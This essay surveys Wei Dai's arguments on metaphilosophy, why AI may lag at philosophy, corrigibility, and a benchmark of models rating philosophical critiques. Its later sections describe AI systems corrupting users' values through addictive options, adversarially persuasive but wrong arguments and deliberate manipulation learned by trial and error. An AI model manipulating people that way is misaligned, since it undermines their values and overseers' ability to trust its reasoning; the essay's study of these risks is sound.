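# Wei Dai on metaphilosophy and whether AI can be trusted with philosophy

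## Why Dai thinks a good future depends on philosophy

Wei Dai is a computer engineer, best known for his work in cryptography, who has written about decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and AI safety since the early 2000s. In 1995 he released Crypto++, an open-source library of encryption code, and in 1998 he published b-money, one of the first descriptions of a digital currency run on a shared public ledger. In his forum profile, Dai lists both and says he was also early to see unsolved philosophical problems as a core obstacle to surviving advanced AI, one he thinks human researchers may never overcome.

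Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how people do it and what makes it succeed. For Dai, "solving" it would mean understanding philosophical reasoning at least as well as people now understand mathematical reasoning, which has explicit axioms and rules of proof. Philosophical competence is more modest. It is the ability to reach good answers to philosophical questions and to know how far to trust them. People can have some of this competence without a theory of it, much as they could do arithmetic long before anyone wrote down axioms for it. Dai has been thinking for over a decade about whether AI can have it and whether anyone could tell. The first topic in Forethought's June 2026 interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, was whether humanity must solve metaphilosophy before it can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future.

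### From science to metaphilosophy

In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai recounts how he came to the subject. At about 10 he liked science, and at about 15 he discovered the philosophy of science, which studies why science works. At about 20 he thought he had found the answer in Bayesian probability, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, combined with the "universal prior", a way of assigning starting probabilities to hypotheses that favours simple ones. But this gave no clear guidance on puzzles about copying, forgetting, or not knowing which of several observers one is. He and others made some progress on these puzzles, but nobody solved them to his satisfaction.

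So he asked where probability comes from. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had tied it to rational choice, and by 25 Dai was working in that field, partly because an AI might need the right decision theory. He and others again made partial progress. By 35 he was asking where decision theory comes from, and his only answer was that philosophers produce it by doing philosophy. This left him asking what philosophers were doing and whether a machine could do it.

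This history explains some of his pessimism. Twice he took up what looked like a well-defined technical question, worked on it for years alongside capable people, and ended with a partial answer and a deeper question. He estimates that at each step, 90 to 99 per cent of the people who had shared his interests did not follow him to the next question. In 2023, at about 45, he reported that he was not making much progress on metaphilosophy by himself and that virtually nobody else was trying.

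One commenter thought there was a good explanation for the loneliness. The commenter wrote that metaphilosophy is so broad a concept that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem ends up there, and that a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion. Dai had made nearly the same observation in the post ("all roads lead to metaphilosophy") but took it as a sign of importance. Breadth alone doesn't show which of them is right. A list of particular questions whose answers matter a great deal would help Dai's case.

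### What hangs on the answers

Dai's *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) lists several questions, including what values and norms are, how to settle the standard disputes in decision theory, whether a universe that can support more computation deserves more concern, whether to discount value that is distant in space or time, and how to divide the benefits of AI fairly among past, present and future people. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running thread of brief posts, he adds the moral status of AI systems, a question that may require understanding consciousness.

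Consciousness is probably the easiest of these to illustrate. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that very advanced technology could sustain a huge population of happy people across the reachable universe, so each year of delay forgoes an enormous amount of good. It concludes that safety matters more than speed. Suppose a civilisation develops this technology safely, decides that digital minds are the most efficient way to create good lives, and converts whole galaxies into computers to run them. If its theory of consciousness is wrong and the computers feel nothing, it has created no happy lives with resources that could have supported more people than have ever lived. If the theory is instead wrong because it classes suffering as contentment, the result is worse than leaving the galaxies alone.

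In this story, the machines run exactly as their builders intended, and the minds inside them may well report that life is good, so nothing fails the way a bridge collapses when its engineer has a false theory of bridges. The difficulty isn't confined to digital minds. In a discussion under one of Dai's short posts, a participant suggested that evolution could have given humans both a desire to stay alive and lives that are, on balance, bad for them.

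### Five routes to a good outcome

Dai built these worries into an argument about AI in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2019. Its premise is that a good long-term future requires correct answers to many philosophical questions that humans find hard. Dai asks how a world with advanced AI could get them right, assuming that everything else about the AI goes well. He first thought of three ways, and other people suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic. The post is only a few paragraphs long and gives people's own weaknesses, competitive pressure and the difficulty of coordinating as general reasons to doubt all five. His more specific doubts are scattered through the comments and his other writing.

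The most direct route is to solve all the important problems ahead of time and program the solutions into the AI. That requires correct answers to problems like those listed above before developers are ready to build the AI. Dai doubts this will happen because of his years of work on probability and decision theory. In his shortform posts, he also blames the early AI safety community for assuming that it could solve the necessary philosophical problems while building a safe AI. He grants that academic philosophy has faults, but says the problems are "genuinely hard".

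Solving metaphilosophy would reduce the list to one problem. An AI with an explicit account of good philosophical reasoning could work on the other questions without help, including ones that no human has thought of yet. But metaphilosophy is itself philosophy, which *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes as what people do with questions that they have no established method for answering. Judging by comparable fields such as metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether any are objectively true), Dai guesses that solving it may take at least several decades. If humans have made little progress by the time AI reaches their level, he expects AI to help far more with technology than with metaphilosophy. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed the post with him at length, was unconvinced. Shah answered that difficulty alone is no argument for starting now, and he saw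 no reason why an AI's usefulness should depend on whether humans had already started.

A third possibility is that the AI could, without any theory, learn philosophical reasoning from humans or run simulations of humans who do the philosophy. An acquaintance whom Dai describes in his 2023 post was fairly confident of a similar plan, in which the first group to build a safe and powerful AI uses its lead to copy human minds into computers and then defers to the copies. Dai concedes that learning might work, since humans developed their philosophical abilities for reasons nobody understands, and AI might develop them for the same reasons. But he thinks relying on this is risky, and he asks how people without a theory of good philosophy would know whether an AI was helping them or pushing them "off the rails".

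The two later suggestions would both give humanity more time. Under one of them, the world coordinates to stop technological progress after it has AI but before it colonises space, and spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI assistance. Dai connects this idea, the long reflection, with the philosopher William MacAskill, and himself thinks it fairly likely that at least a hundred years would be necessary. Every country would have to agree to stop, and keep agreeing for longer than any human institution has lasted. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) adds Dai's deeper objection that the long reflection treats lack of thinking time as humanity's main defect, when humans are not safe enough to oversee powerful AI in the first place.

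On the other route, developers make AIs corrigible, meaning that the AIs accept correction and direction from the people responsible for them. Some of those people care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they have the answers. For the future to turn out mostly good this way, enough people must care about this, their AIs must be able to protect them, and the world must avoid a disaster caused by anyone's philosophical ignorance in the meantime. Shah was most optimistic about this route. Dai mainly worried that AIs could corrupt the values of the people they answer to, whether or not anyone intended it.

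How much safety the five routes offer depends on whether they can fail separately. If each had a 30 per cent chance of success (an invented figure) and the chances were independent, all five would fail only about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵), and Dai's argument would be much weaker. If they all depended on the same missing piece, and that piece had a 30 per cent chance of being found, they would fail together 70 per cent of the time.

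Dai's later comments put him closer to the second case. He writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that agreeing on the right way to reflect about values seems to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone accepts it. A successful long reflection would then depend on solving the problem it was supposed to leave time for. Corrigible AI depends on metaphilosophy in a similar way, because one of the two technical defences against value corruption that Dai finds most promising is an AI that understands metaphilosophy well enough to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. The other defence, consulting idealised versions of humans after the fact, belongs with learning from humans. So the routes overlap a lot, though not completely. For example, a direct solution to the most urgent problems could come without any general theory.

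### Is the list only a lack of imagination?

Shmi, the first commenter to reply to the post, distrusts any claim outside mathematics that something can happen in only so many ways, and called this one a typical "argument from lack of imagination". Dai answered that he had not claimed these were the only routes, just the ones he and others had found so far, and that he had asked elsewhere for more. But he did think that if people look for a solution for some years and every plausible approach seems hard, the problem is probably hard.

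Shmi partly accepted this and offered a parallel from physics. In the 1950s and 60s, physicists who had succeeded with electromagnetism moved on to gravity, the weakest of the forces, and few of them expected to be stuck half a century later. The parallel supports Dai, but less than it seems to, because many physicists worked on gravity, while Dai's complaint is that almost nobody works on metaphilosophy, and a short search by a few people can't rule out much.

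Commenters proposed more routes. One, greylag, suggested that AI might make philosophical problems easier by giving people new tools for thought, as Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments did for the study of cooperation. Another wanted to turn the questions into scientific ones, so that consciousness, for example, becomes a matter for neuroscience. A third, avturchin, suggested that humanity refrain from acting on philosophical answers in irreversible ways, which would mean giving up astronomically large opportunities. This last proposal is close to a long reflection without the halt, and someone would still have to make everyone comply. The scientific proposal fits less easily into Dai's list. It has precedent, since many questions left philosophy once science could study them, but it is unclear what experiment would settle which decision theory is right or how much weight distant people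 should get.

### A fairly good future and the best one

Shmi's second example from physics supports the opposite conclusion. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, contains a mathematical flaw that led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years. Physicists found a way to calculate around the flaw, and the theory is now the most precise they have, though it is still inconsistent. Perhaps AI safety could likewise get by with adequate answers.

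Another commenter, William_S, developed this into probably the best objection in the thread. He suggested that it may not be so hard to solve philosophical problems well enough for "a pretty good future" that also avoids the bad outcomes. Full answers might be necessary only for the best future, and might be impossible to get. Dai seemed to assume, without saying so, that even a fairly good future needs a great deal of philosophy.

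Dai allowed a significant chance that humanity would get lucky in this way, but he didn't want to rely on it, and he pointed to his earlier post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). The title refers to Bostrom's argument, and the post looks for value far greater than even that of Bostrom's galaxies of happy people. Our universe might be a simulation running inside a much larger or richer one. If so, our descendants might be able to affect that universe by exploiting a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might let them out from kindness or a wish for company. Dai also considers that we might have influence without any simulation, because superintelligent beings elsewhere might work out what we would decide and act on it. His rough plan is for a superintelligence descended from humanity to decide first whether the attempt is wise, then to use some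 of this universe's resources to search for such larger universes and work out how best to act.

Whether or not the scenario is plausible, it shows that a civilisation might have to get many philosophical steps right to achieve most of the value open to it. People could fail to notice the possibility, miscalculate what it is worth, misjudge how to value the strange things in another universe, or choose the wrong way to exert influence. No experiment seems able to correct them at any step. Dai therefore wants AIs whose philosophical competence grows along with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' philosophical errors instead of merely deferring to the users.

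Dai himself compares the scenario to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so immense that, by naive arithmetic, you should hand it over however unlikely the story is. He isn't sure about the comparison. Solving that puzzle might show that nobody should try to leave a simulation, but he doubts the analogy is close enough to make this likely. In any case, he is asking only that people reach a position from which they could find out the right choice, not that they try to leave now.

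William_S could now accept that more effort on philosophy is worthwhile because large amounts of value are at risk. He did not accept that a fairly good future is doomed without it, and *Beyond Astronomical Waste* gives him no reason to. Happy descendants who never influence another universe would have missed the best future, but most people would still call theirs a good one. The post gives no cause for alarm to someone who doesn't think missing an immense and speculative prize is a catastrophe.

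The same disagreement came up again in 2023. The commenter who had found metaphilosophy too broad argued that ordinary decent values and a willingness to settle for "good enough" would prevent most of the worst futures. On this view, the danger comes from people who try to maximise the good. But people who settle for good enough still have to recognise it. A civilisation that is wrong about consciousness could aim for a merely pleasant future and believe it had achieved one, when it had in fact filled its galaxies with machines that feel nothing or that suffer.

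Dai answered William_S by citing a second post, about AI-driven changes to human values. He thought people whose values had gone wrong, through manipulation or unfamiliarity with their new circumstances, could lose the fairly good future as well as the best one, and he saw few ways to prevent this other than a lot more philosophical progress.

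## What philosophical reasoning is, and why AI may not learn it

Further philosophical progress would depend on an ability that Dai finds puzzling. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), he asks why humans can do philosophy at all. People once had no concept of probability, but they learned to work out the expected value of a gamble, then developed Bayesian probability and the universal prior. More recently, some realised that even these are probably wrong or incomplete. None of this would have helped a forager or an early farmer survive, so it is hard to see why evolution would produce minds capable of it.

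### A mind that cannot question its own starting point

Intelligence alone doesn't seem to explain the ability to reason philosophically. Dai's counterexample is an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that scores every possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. He argues that such an agent could be extremely capable and still be unable to discover that its own prior is wrong.

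A prior is the set of probabilities an agent gives to its hypotheses before seeing any evidence. In Bayesian updating, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays there, because zero times anything is zero.

In an invented example, a device alternates strictly between heads and tails. The agent's prior covers only two hypotheses, at 50 per cent each: that every result is random with an even chance of heads, and that every result is random with a 60 per cent chance of heads. After 100 results, half of them heads, the agent puts about 89 per cent on the even chance. After 1,000 it is practically certain. A child would have spotted the pattern within a dozen results, but more data only makes the agent more confident in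 a false hypothesis.

The universal prior leaves out much less. It gives some probability to every pattern that a computer program can generate, and alternation is one of the simplest. But there are well-defined sequences that no program can generate. If the world contained one, the agent would keep moving to longer programs that fitted the results so far. It would never consider that no program generates the sequence, though humans looking at the same prior saw that it might be missing something. The agent couldn't fix this by choosing a better prior either, because it would use the old prior to calculate the expected utility of changing, and the old prior gives no weight to the worlds where the change would help.

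Dai has three possible explanations for the difference and doesn't know how to choose between them. Perhaps almost every possible mind can do philosophy, and utility maximisers are unusual exceptions. Perhaps evolution produced the ability as a side effect while selecting for something else. Or perhaps the ability is rare and humans were lucky. If nearly all minds can do philosophy, AI developers will get the ability without working for it. If humans were lucky, developers could build a system that surpasses people in every science and still has the agent's blind spot.

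In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog draws an optimistic conclusion from the side-effect explanation. Evolution never rewarded anyone for solving philosophical puzzles, yet people gained some philosophical knowledge, so developers who aim directly at clear thinking should do better. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

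The analogy is weaker than it looks, because only creatures that can do philosophy ever wonder why they can. We would observe one success whether the ability came easily or by a fluke. Bentham's Bulldog also gives a better reason for optimism, which is that AIs learn from human writing and may pick up human intuitions from it. If they could copy our ability, they wouldn't need to get lucky themselves, but whether they can depends on what there is to copy.

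### Confusion, and the slow way out of it

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai attributes people's lack of an established method for answering some questions to distributional shift, a change that puts a learner in situations unlike those it learned from. A program that has learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs will call a toaster one or the other. Humans can sometimes notice that a question lies outside their experience, such as whether insects or the learning algorithms inside AI systems deserve moral concern, and feel confused instead of answering from habit. He thinks philosophical reasoning may let people extend what they know to such cases in a principled way, whereas machine learning systems extend what they have learned more or less at random.

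One commenter thought ordinary Bayesian updating could account for the confusion. If a coin comes up heads 1,000 times and then tails, an agent that was sure of heads must spread its belief over more possibilities, and feeling confused could be what this is like. That covers surprises the agent has a hypothesis for, but the agent watching the alternating device is never surprised in this way. Its belief keeps narrowing, and it has no sign that both of its hypotheses are wrong.

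Dai also describes philosophy as a slow but general kind of problem solving that may be able to handle any question. He thinks individuals have little chance of reaching justified confidence on many philosophical questions even if they spend their lives on them, and humanity has worked on some for thousands of years. So people have done better by using philosophy to find faster methods. They developed the philosophy of science instead of philosophizing about each scientific problem, logic instead of individual proofs, and decision theory instead of individual decisions. Metaphilosophy would apply the same approach to philosophy itself.

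Commenters on the 2010 post disagreed about how often the trick works. One could find no field that had left philosophy in the previous 30 years, and thought there was a decent case that none had in 150. Others named psychology, mathematical logic (separate by about 1930), and the logics of possibility and knowledge, which Saul Kripke put on a firm footing around 1960 and computer scientists now use. Even if all of these count, the trick has worked only once every few decades.

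Several people doubted that studying metaphilosophy would make philosophical problems easier to solve. One wrote that someone who can't understand mathematics would not inspire confidence by announcing a switch to metamathematics. Another argued that you must already know a lot about a hard philosophical problem to know that a computation will solve it, so a solution to metaphilosophy would probably come after people had made progress on many particular questions and seen what the answers had in common. Dai replied that a general class of problems can be easier to understand than its members. For example, programmers who are baffled by a decision can get an AI to solve it by giving the AI a good decision theory. But he said the work had a small chance of a high return. He thought part of that return would be evidence that the problem really is hard, which might help persuade people to accept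 sacrifices such as halting technological progress.

### An answer that may still change

Dai calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics in how disputes get settled. A proof ends a mathematical dispute, perhaps after another round or two of fixing mistakes. He compares this to NP, the class of computational problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. In philosophy, an argument meets a counterargument, which meets another, and there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough to settle every question. A good explanation from a commenter is that any proof breaks down into small steps of kinds that mathematicians already accept. Philosophers have no agreed list of permitted steps, so they can dispute any step and any objection to it.

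Dai borrows a model of this from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that writes symbols on a tape and stops when it has finished, so its user knows that the answer is final. A general Turing machine can change what it has already written. It counts as solving a problem if it makes only a finite number of changes and the last version is correct, even if it never stops running.

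No ordinary Turing machine can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but a general Turing machine can, because it is allowed to change its answer. It writes "never stops", runs the program, and changes the answer to "stops" if the program stops. It makes at most one change and always ends up right. But if you read "never stops" on the tape after a million steps, you can't tell whether that answer will later change.

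Philosophical conclusions have the same defect. One commenter gave the example of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which by that account stood for 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief and a good reason for it, but doesn't know the time. The theory's long survival did not show that it was final.

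Some methods may still be better than others. A participant in the 2010 discussion pointed to work by the philosopher Kevin T. Kelly, who accepts that inquirers may have to change their conclusions several times and prefers methods that reach the truth with the fewest changes. But the comparison with a general Turing machine assumes that the changes eventually end in the right answer, which nobody has shown for philosophy.

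### Copying a philosopher

If a machine like this were your only way to solve important problems, Dai writes, you would try to work out its design and build more of them. If you couldn't, you would protect it. Some of the five routes protect human philosophy this way, by halting technological progress or keeping simulated humans somewhere safe. The alternative is to train an AI on the machine's visible behaviour and hope for a close enough copy. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* discusses a related aim. Dai sees two obstacles to copying the machine. It may contain a state that observers can't see, and without knowing how it works, nobody can check that the copy would eventually settle on the same answers.

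He makes this more concrete with a three-part model of philosophical reasoning. Philosophers propose ideas and arguments, and they evaluate the ones already proposed. What they have read and argued about also updates a hidden state, which changes how they propose and evaluate from then on. For instance, Gettier's counterexamples refuted one definition of knowledge, but philosophers also learned from them to check whether every later definition would count a lucky guess as knowledge, and most of that learning took place in people's heads.

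Dai suspects that machine learning could capture evaluation fairly well. He thinks proposing new arguments would be much harder to learn because there are too few examples, and the hidden state might be impossible to learn because nobody can observe it. One shortcut would therefore be to train a judge on human evaluations, then have a computer search for the argument the judge scores highest. Dai thinks this has some chance of working, but he sees no way to be confident that leaving out the other two parts wouldn't end in disaster, especially in the long run.

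An invented example shows how it could fail. Suppose 1 argument in 10,000 is unsound but outscores every sound one with the learned judge. Any search that includes such an argument will select an unsound one as the winner. This happens about 1 per cent of the time in a search over 100 independent candidates and more than 99.99 per cent of the time in a search over 100,000, even though the judge is the same in both. Human philosophers don't generate arguments by searching for high scores, so they may seldom meet the ones that would fool them. Their way of proposing arguments could be protecting their judgement without anyone having noticed.

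Language models have made part of this look dated. They routinely propose philosophical arguments, and Bentham's Bulldog rates their answers above those of most undergraduates, though below those of doctoral students. They evidently had enough training data to produce competent arguments, but the shortage may still limit original ones. The hidden state is also still missing from the data, since published philosophy mostly records people's conclusions. When a commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* asked Dai whether he expected language models to be worse at philosophy than at other tasks, he wasn't sure.

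### Looking for agreement

The first commenter on the 2019 post proposed a way to manage without a theory. Researchers could build successively better models of philosophical reasoning, then compare them with one another and with human reasoning that they had kept out of the training data. A model would count as agreeing with the others if it produced an answer they judged acceptable and not disastrous, even if it wasn't identical to theirs. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on what most of them endorsed.

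Dai thought this could work but was much riskier than either solving metaphilosophy or giving a group of excellent thinkers a safe environment and unlimited time. Researchers test for the errors they can think of, so they might miss whole classes of philosophical problems on which every model fails. Gettier's case supports him, because models that had learned from philosophers before Gettier could have agreed with one another, and with those philosophers, that knowledge is justified true belief.

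A newer plan, which Bentham's Bulldog attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, tries to obtain some outside evidence. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, with some relying more on intuition, for example, and others putting more weight on simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then trust the ones that did best on philosophy. This is an improvement, because success at forecasting is evidence of something besides agreement. But the plan works only if the habits of reasoning that succeed on checkable questions also succeed in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog admits that they might not, and that in ethics even perfect habits may be useless without the right intuitions to start from. Dai said in 2023 that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally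 well for science and philosophy, when the ways humans make progress in the two look so different.

### Whether there is a right way to do philosophy

All of this assumes that there is a right way to do philosophy. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and the commenter who had found metaphilosophy too broad, questioned this in a comment on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He suggested that perhaps no metaphilosophy is "correct" and people simply make things up from their prior beliefs and their surroundings. There would then be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. But he allowed that people might find something universal, as mathematicians did when they discovered that very different definitions of computation were equivalent.

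Dai called this "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it. His 2010 post contains some evidence on each side. The fault in the utility maximiser's prior doesn't seem to depend on any peculiarity of human minds, and an agent that can't see it looks defective, not just different. But Dai thought objective truth in ethics was either absent or much harder to find. So there might be a right way to reason about probability but not about value.

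Even if Leahy is right, people may not be able to ignore the subject. Another commenter pointed out that an AI can't look up the right method if there isn't one, so people would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before delegating anything to agents smarter than themselves. Leahy thought this was not unreasonable, and said the best way to achieve it was to buy time and improve global coordination.

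Leahy also argued that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. He expected to clear up more of his philosophical confusion by building a company than by thinking hard in isolation. Just as physicists build particle accelerators to understand fundamental reality, he wrote, philosophers who want to understand the human condition should do something equally demanding, like creating an institution or persuading people. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and who had ever succeeded that way. Leahy replied that acting in the world had taught him a lot about practical decisions and his own values, but he named no standard philosophical problem that it had settled.

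Newcomb's problem shows how a philosophical dispute can continue even when everyone agrees about the outcomes. A very reliable predictor puts $1,000 in an open box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if it has predicted that you will leave the open one behind. You can take only the closed box or both. People who take only the closed box usually leave with far more money. People who favour taking both accept this, but reply that the predictor has already acted, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. Many professional philosophers favour taking both, which Dai cites as a sign that people often can't recognise good philosophy, but a philosopher who takes both could say that Dai is the one failing to recognise it.

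### Philosophy as one more science

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, denies that philosophy is special in the way Dai's argument requires. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), a LessWrong post, explains his position and its implications for AI. Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Theoretical physics, for example, may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. In his view, philosophers make progress as other scientists do, through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre. If he is right, an AI that can use the methods of science should also be able to use those of philosophy, and developers could set many copies to work on small pieces of a problem at once.

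Williamson also answers the demand for contact with reality. In an essay in The Philosopher, he points out that mathematics does without experiments and is more rigorous and reliable than any natural science. This is an effective reply to Leahy, since mathematicians follow very long chains of abstract reasoning and mostly don't go wrong. It is less effective against Dai, who would say that mathematicians avoid mistakes by using proofs and that philosophers have nothing similar.

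The first comment on the 2026 post gives Dai's full case. Mathematics has a formal basis in logic and set theory, and science has one in Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian updating with the universal prior. Both are far from perfect, and Dai's example of the utility maximiser shows one of the gaps, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. If philosophy were just another science, it would be hard to explain why people understand its workings so much less well, and why they have made slower progress both in doing it and in getting AI to do it. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but is not confident.

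Philosophy may appear to lag because, as a commenter noted in 2010, a question stops counting as philosophy once it has a definite answer, and becomes mathematics or science. The field would then always look underdeveloped, because only the unanswered questions would remain in it. On this view, there may be no single philosophical method for an AI to lack. Some of today's questions could become tractable with AI's help while others do not, and the state of the whole field would be a poor guide to which ones.

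Even if Williamson is entirely right, philosophy would still be harder to automate than science. Developers can train an AI on mathematics or programming by checking its answers and rewarding the correct ones. They don't have a similar set of settled answers about consciousness or the value of distant lives, so they would have to reward whatever reasoning people find convincing.

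## Why bad philosophy from AI could go unnoticed

Rewarding an AI for reasoning that people find convincing is safe only if bad reasoning seldom convinces them. In 2018 Dai argued that AI safety researchers shouldn't assume humans are the safe part of a system that combines humans with AI. Human minds consist partly of learned modules that nobody designed with much foresight, so he expects these modules to have the known faults of machine learning. These faults include problems with distributional shift and vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs found by searching for ones that fool a learned system. For instance, changes to a photograph that are too small to see can make an image classifier name the wrong object.

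Dai used to think of human failings as something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning made him more pessimistic. He came to think that people might behave sensibly only in a small range of possible situations, and badly outside it.

### How values go wrong

Value corruption is a change in a person's values caused by manipulation, bad argument or unfamiliar circumstances rather than good reasoning. Dai illustrates how quickly circumstances can become unfamiliar with a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures who seem sentient. Is it acceptable to shut the game down? Does it matter whether you save it first, whether you ever intend to resume it, or whether identical creatures are living in another copy? Human instincts developed in a world where nobody could save or copy a mind. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default,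 because if shutting it down is fine, running it wastes resources that could do some good.

One commenter thought Dai had this backwards, and that instinct protects people from their own reflection. For example, someone's theory of society may call for killing a whole class of people, but they instinctively feel that they shouldn't. Dai came to see intuition and explicit reasoning as checks on each other, and confusion as a sign that they disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and a person can be confident enough in one to override the other. He suggests Nazism and cults as cases where people defeated this check in others, and he doubts it would hold against something much better at persuasion.

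An AI could corrupt values while doing what its users asked. It might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could adjust, or invent entertainments far more addictive than today's video games. If you asked it to find out what you would like most, it would search a huge range of options for the one you responded to most strongly, which is also how one finds an adversarial example. If you asked for help with a moral question, it might give you an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

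Other people's AIs could do the same on purpose, and Dai thinks attack is easier than defence. A manipulator can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the desired view, so an AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. You could refuse all outside contact, including with humans who might be repeating what an AI told them, but you would lose the conversations that improve your values.

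Another commenter asked what it could mean for someone's values to be wrong. An image classifier is wrong when its label doesn't match the object in the photograph, but there seems to be nothing that a person's values have to match. A third participant suggested using what idealised versions of ourselves, of a kind we endorse, would think of our behaviour as the standard. This works well enough for addictions and cults, but it is less useful when a philosophical argument changes someone's mind, because people disagree about which changes an idealised version would welcome.

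### Asking the overseer

In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai argues that a corrigible AI can harm its users through the questions it asks to avoid doing something they might regret. Suppose an AI could remove a father's grief for his dead son and is unsure whether he would want that. To ask him, it has to describe the option, and his answer may depend on whether it first mentions the relief or what he would stop feeling about his son. Knowing that the option exists may also make it hard for him to go on grieving as he did before. The AI can't avoid these problems by asking him how to phrase the question.

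Rohin Shah replied that such a question would presumably corrupt the person even if the person thought of it without the AI. He also suggested that the AI could hold back dangerous questions while it helped people develop a theory of value corruption. Shah expected overseers who care about philosophy to worry about their values drifting, as many people already do, and to make this clear to the AI. Deliberate corruption seemed to him more like an incentive problem for policy work to address.

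Holding back dangerous questions works only if the AI can recognise them before anyone has the theory. The theory would also have to distinguish good arguments from persuasive ones, which is much of what Dai wants from metaphilosophy. He added that people can want to be cautious without knowing how. For instance, making AIs answer to a few careful overseers instead of to everyone would give those overseers enormous power, which corrupts people in its own way.

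### Why philosophy may lag

These dangers grow if AI speeds up technology more than it speeds up philosophy, and Dai expects it to. He gives three reasons in his exchange with Shah. Experiments, simulations and real-world results expose mistakes in science and engineering, so developers can push machine learning hard in those fields without it going far wrong. AI also has much more scientific writing than philosophical writing to learn from, at least ten times as much by his guess. And customers pay for technical ability, so developers will spend more on it.

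Mathematics has the best feedback. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). OpenAI published the proof along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician doesn't have to trust the model, or even follow its reasoning, to know that the proof is correct. The only thing people still have to check is that the statement in Lean is the conjecture they had in mind.

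Philosophy has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" if people can make progress on it only by debating arguments. Most philosophical questions are conceptual in this sense, and so are some questions about formal work, such as whether a mathematical definition of fairness captures what people mean by the word. A computer can verify every theorem about that definition without showing that the definition is the right one.

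Shah thought the gap might shrink instead. He reasoned that animals have some capacity for technology and none for philosophy, and that humans are "just barely" capable of philosophical progress, so AI may have more room to improve on us there. He also pointed out that the internet holds plenty of philosophy, while many experiments produce very little data. He expected AI to develop roughly as humans did and end up with a similar balance of abilities. But he called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong, and accepted that real-world feedback gives technology an advantage wherever developers apply machine learning directly.

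Even if Shah is right about the room for improvement, developers would still need some way to tell when a model had improved.

### Testing models on philosophy

Researchers have published few tests of this, and these measure agreement with human judges. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of short arguments on subjects including ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on qualities such as whether its claims were correct and how much it weakened the argument, and language models then rated the same critiques. The main comparison penalized a model whenever it ranked two critiques of an argument in the opposite order from the lead rater, with a larger penalty when she thought one was much better. The penalty was 0.173 for random guessing, 0.158 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model.

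Newer and larger models generally did better, which supports Shah's view. But the "thinking" modes that had produced rapid progress in mathematics and programming made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1 improved slightly, from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that models learn this kind of thinking on problems with checkable answers and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual ones. This is close to what one would expect from Dai's argument about feedback.

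One of the mistakes shows how an error could get past a reader. The argument in question tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what she believes, and you can accept it while thinking she is mistaken. The moral claim enters with the second premise, that she is right about everything. Three experts gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and argued, fluently and at length, that the first premise "smuggles in" moral content. Someone who hadn't already seen the mistake might well find that convincing.

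The scores should be read with some caution. The researchers' long critiques were almost always strong and the models' were often weak, so a model could score well by recognising style. One researcher also rated nearly every critique, while each of her colleagues rated far fewer.

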